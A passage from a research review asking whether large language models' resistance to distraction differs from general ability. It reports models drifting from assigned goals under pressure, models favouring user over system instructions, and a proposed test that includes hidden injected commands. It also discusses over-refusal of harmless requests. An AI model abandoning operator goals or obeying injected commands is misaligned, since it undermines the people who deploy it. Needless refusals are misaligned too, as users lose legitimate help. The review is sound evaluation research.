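Menon and colleagues then tested whether models that obey the instruction hierarchy also resist drift. They gave each model one goal in the system message and a contradictory goal in the user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system message in every run and also resisted drift. Qwen3-235B came next in obedience but was among the most prone to drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user's message, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen did. The researchers conclude that obeying the hierarchy poorly predicts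 resistance to drift. With so few models and ten runs each, they can't rule out a moderate relationship, but the two abilities are clearly distinct.

Results also changed with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well from inherited drift there, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had kept to their goal under pressure in the trading simulation, drifted. A model might abandon the goal of favoring insured patients because it objects to it rather than because it is distracted.

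Another reason goal drift is weak evidence about distraction is that most of the pressure consisted of arguments for a different goal rather than irrelevant material. The closest thing to ordinary distraction was a set of unrelated technical questions from coworkers. Menon and colleagues left these questions out because in early trials they led to long exchanges without adding much drift.

### Is it just general ability?

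A stronger general model may resist distractors because it understands the task better. *Unable to Forget* (2025) supports this view. It found that resistance to proactive interference, in which earlier information gets in the way of later information, depended strongly on model size and only weakly on how much text the model could accept. In contrast, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that larger models did better at memory tasks but not at the flanker task or at a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes. Old information in a memory task and the flanking arrows in a flanker task are both distractors, so these results suggest that different tests of resistance to distraction measure different things.

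Factor analysis addresses the question more directly by looking for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) apply such methods to general benchmarks, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies them to safety benchmarks.

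| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 general benchmarks | One factor, with 75% of the variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 general benchmarks | One component, with 90% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | Two components, the first with 39% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | Safety benchmarks | Three factors, with 77% (one alone: 47%) |

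In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variance, but up to three factors passed the statistical test.

General ability clearly accounts for much of what ordinary benchmarks measure, but the figure of 90 per cent deserves little weight because it comes from only 19 models and five tests. Samples like these can also exaggerate the general factor, because newer models tend to be better at everything and mixing old and new ones produces strong correlations almost automatically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that was also small, with 29 models, in which even three factors did not fit the data well by the usual standards.

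None of the general batteries measured how much accuracy models lose to distractors, so their results can't show that resistance to distraction is part of general ability. *CogBattery* did include tasks that require control. Its first component correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, which suggests that size explains much of the performance on those tasks.

The safety benchmarks are a useful comparison because they measure how models behave as well as what they can do. Strictness in refusing requests formed one factor, almost unrelated to another that included truthfulness. A benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful was at the opposite end of the strictness factor from benchmarks of harmful requests, which means that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The models seem to differ in their threshold for refusing, and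 differences in resistance to distraction could also reflect a threshold. A factor analysis that included only distraction rates might produce a separate factor that looks like a capability but reflects caution.

### Changing resistance without changing ability

Su and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can change resistance to distraction and general ability separately, which shouldn't be possible if resistance were only a by-product of general ability. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 2,000 texts containing stray remarks, and rewarded it for each of the five requirements it met. In every training example, the instruction and the text came in the same message. The table shows scores before and after training, including on IFEval and IFBench, which are general tests of following instructions.

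| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stray remarks, text and instruction together | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Stray remarks, instruction after the text | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| Stray remarks, instruction in the system message | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| IFBench | 28.6 | 29.3 |

Resistance to distraction improved by 3 to 15.5 points, while general instruction-following improved by less than one point. The largest gain was in a format the model had not been trained on. Similarly, GPT-5-Mini became much better at following the instruction hierarchy after training on IH-Challenge, without getting worse at science or mathematics.

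But the same generator produced both the practice texts and the test texts, drawing on one pool of about 40 kinds of remark. The study doesn't show that the model became better at ignoring hard negatives or pop-ups, and it didn't test whether knowledge or reasoning stayed the same. The model may also have learned to ignore everything in a text that looks like an instruction, which would make it more cautious but no better at discriminating.

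Training can also reduce resistance to distraction. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to reason about images with the models they came from. The researchers edited 506 images to add something true but irrelevant to the question, and had people check that the edits didn't change the right answer.

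| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, distractor added | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| + MMR1 reasoning training | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| + MM-Eureka reasoning training | 81.6 | 71.9 | 9.7 |
| + OpenVLThinker reasoning training | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |

Every reasoning version in the table did slightly better than its base model on the original images, but its performance dropped more when distractors were added. Two other reasoning versions did worse than their base model on the original images and also had larger drops. With 506 images, some of the differences could be due to chance, but all six reasoning versions dropped more than their base models.

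The reasoning versions coped with blur and other image damage about as well as their base models did. On 91 per cent of the images that both had originally answered correctly, they either both kept the right answer or both lost it. So the training made the models worse at ignoring meaningful but irrelevant material, perhaps because longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to use it, but it didn't make them fragile in general.

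The choice of training data may matter too. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang compared versions of Olmo-3-7B trained from the same starting point on different data. Question-and-answer data raised accuracy from 25.4 to 44.9 per cent, and data on mathematics, code and reasoning raised it to 43.1 per cent. But the worst-tail loss was 20.0 points with the question-and-answer data and 16.1 points with the other data. There was only one model of each kind, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

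There is reasonably good evidence that resistance to distraction can differ from general ability. However, the training results and the disagreement between tests suggest that there are several partly separate kinds of resistance, and the evidence that one capability covers pop-ups, hard negatives and stray instructions is weak.

### A study that could decide the matter

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure several kinds of resistance in the same models. On the railway's site, they could test the same bookings without distractors and with four kinds of distractor: a banner whose salience they measured in the agent's own input, a Saturday fare that resembles the right one, a long irrelevant passage, and a hidden command. Some pages would carry valid alerts, such as a notice that Friday's trains are cancelled, so that an agent couldn't do well by ignoring everything.

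The bookings would have to be hard enough for the best models to fail some of them on clean pages. Each agent would repeat each booking until its scores were reliable. The researchers would predict each agent's score on the cluttered pages from its clean score and from separate tests of general ability, then measure how far its actual score differed from the prediction. This would replace simply taking the difference between the clean and cluttered scores. They would also choose a scale in advance.

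The sample would need many families of models, because versions of the same model are too alike to count as independent. *CogBattery* used 54 models from 23 families, which was still rather few. When it simulated a grouping as strong as the human one, the measured improvement in prediction was clearly above zero in only 26 of 100 simulations.

The final part would be an experiment in which researchers train some copies of a model on bookings with a single kind of distractor and give other copies the same amount of training on clean bookings. They would then test both groups on all four kinds of distractor, the valid alerts and general ability.

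Resistance to distraction would be a single, separate capability if agents that resisted one distractor better than their general ability predicted also did so with the others, and if training against one distractor improved d′ for all of them without changing general ability. If general ability explained all the differences in resistance between agents, measuring resistance separately would add little. If training against banners helped only with banners, developers would need to test and train for each kind of distractor separately, and a single "distraction score" would be of very little use for predicting how an agent would handle a new kind.
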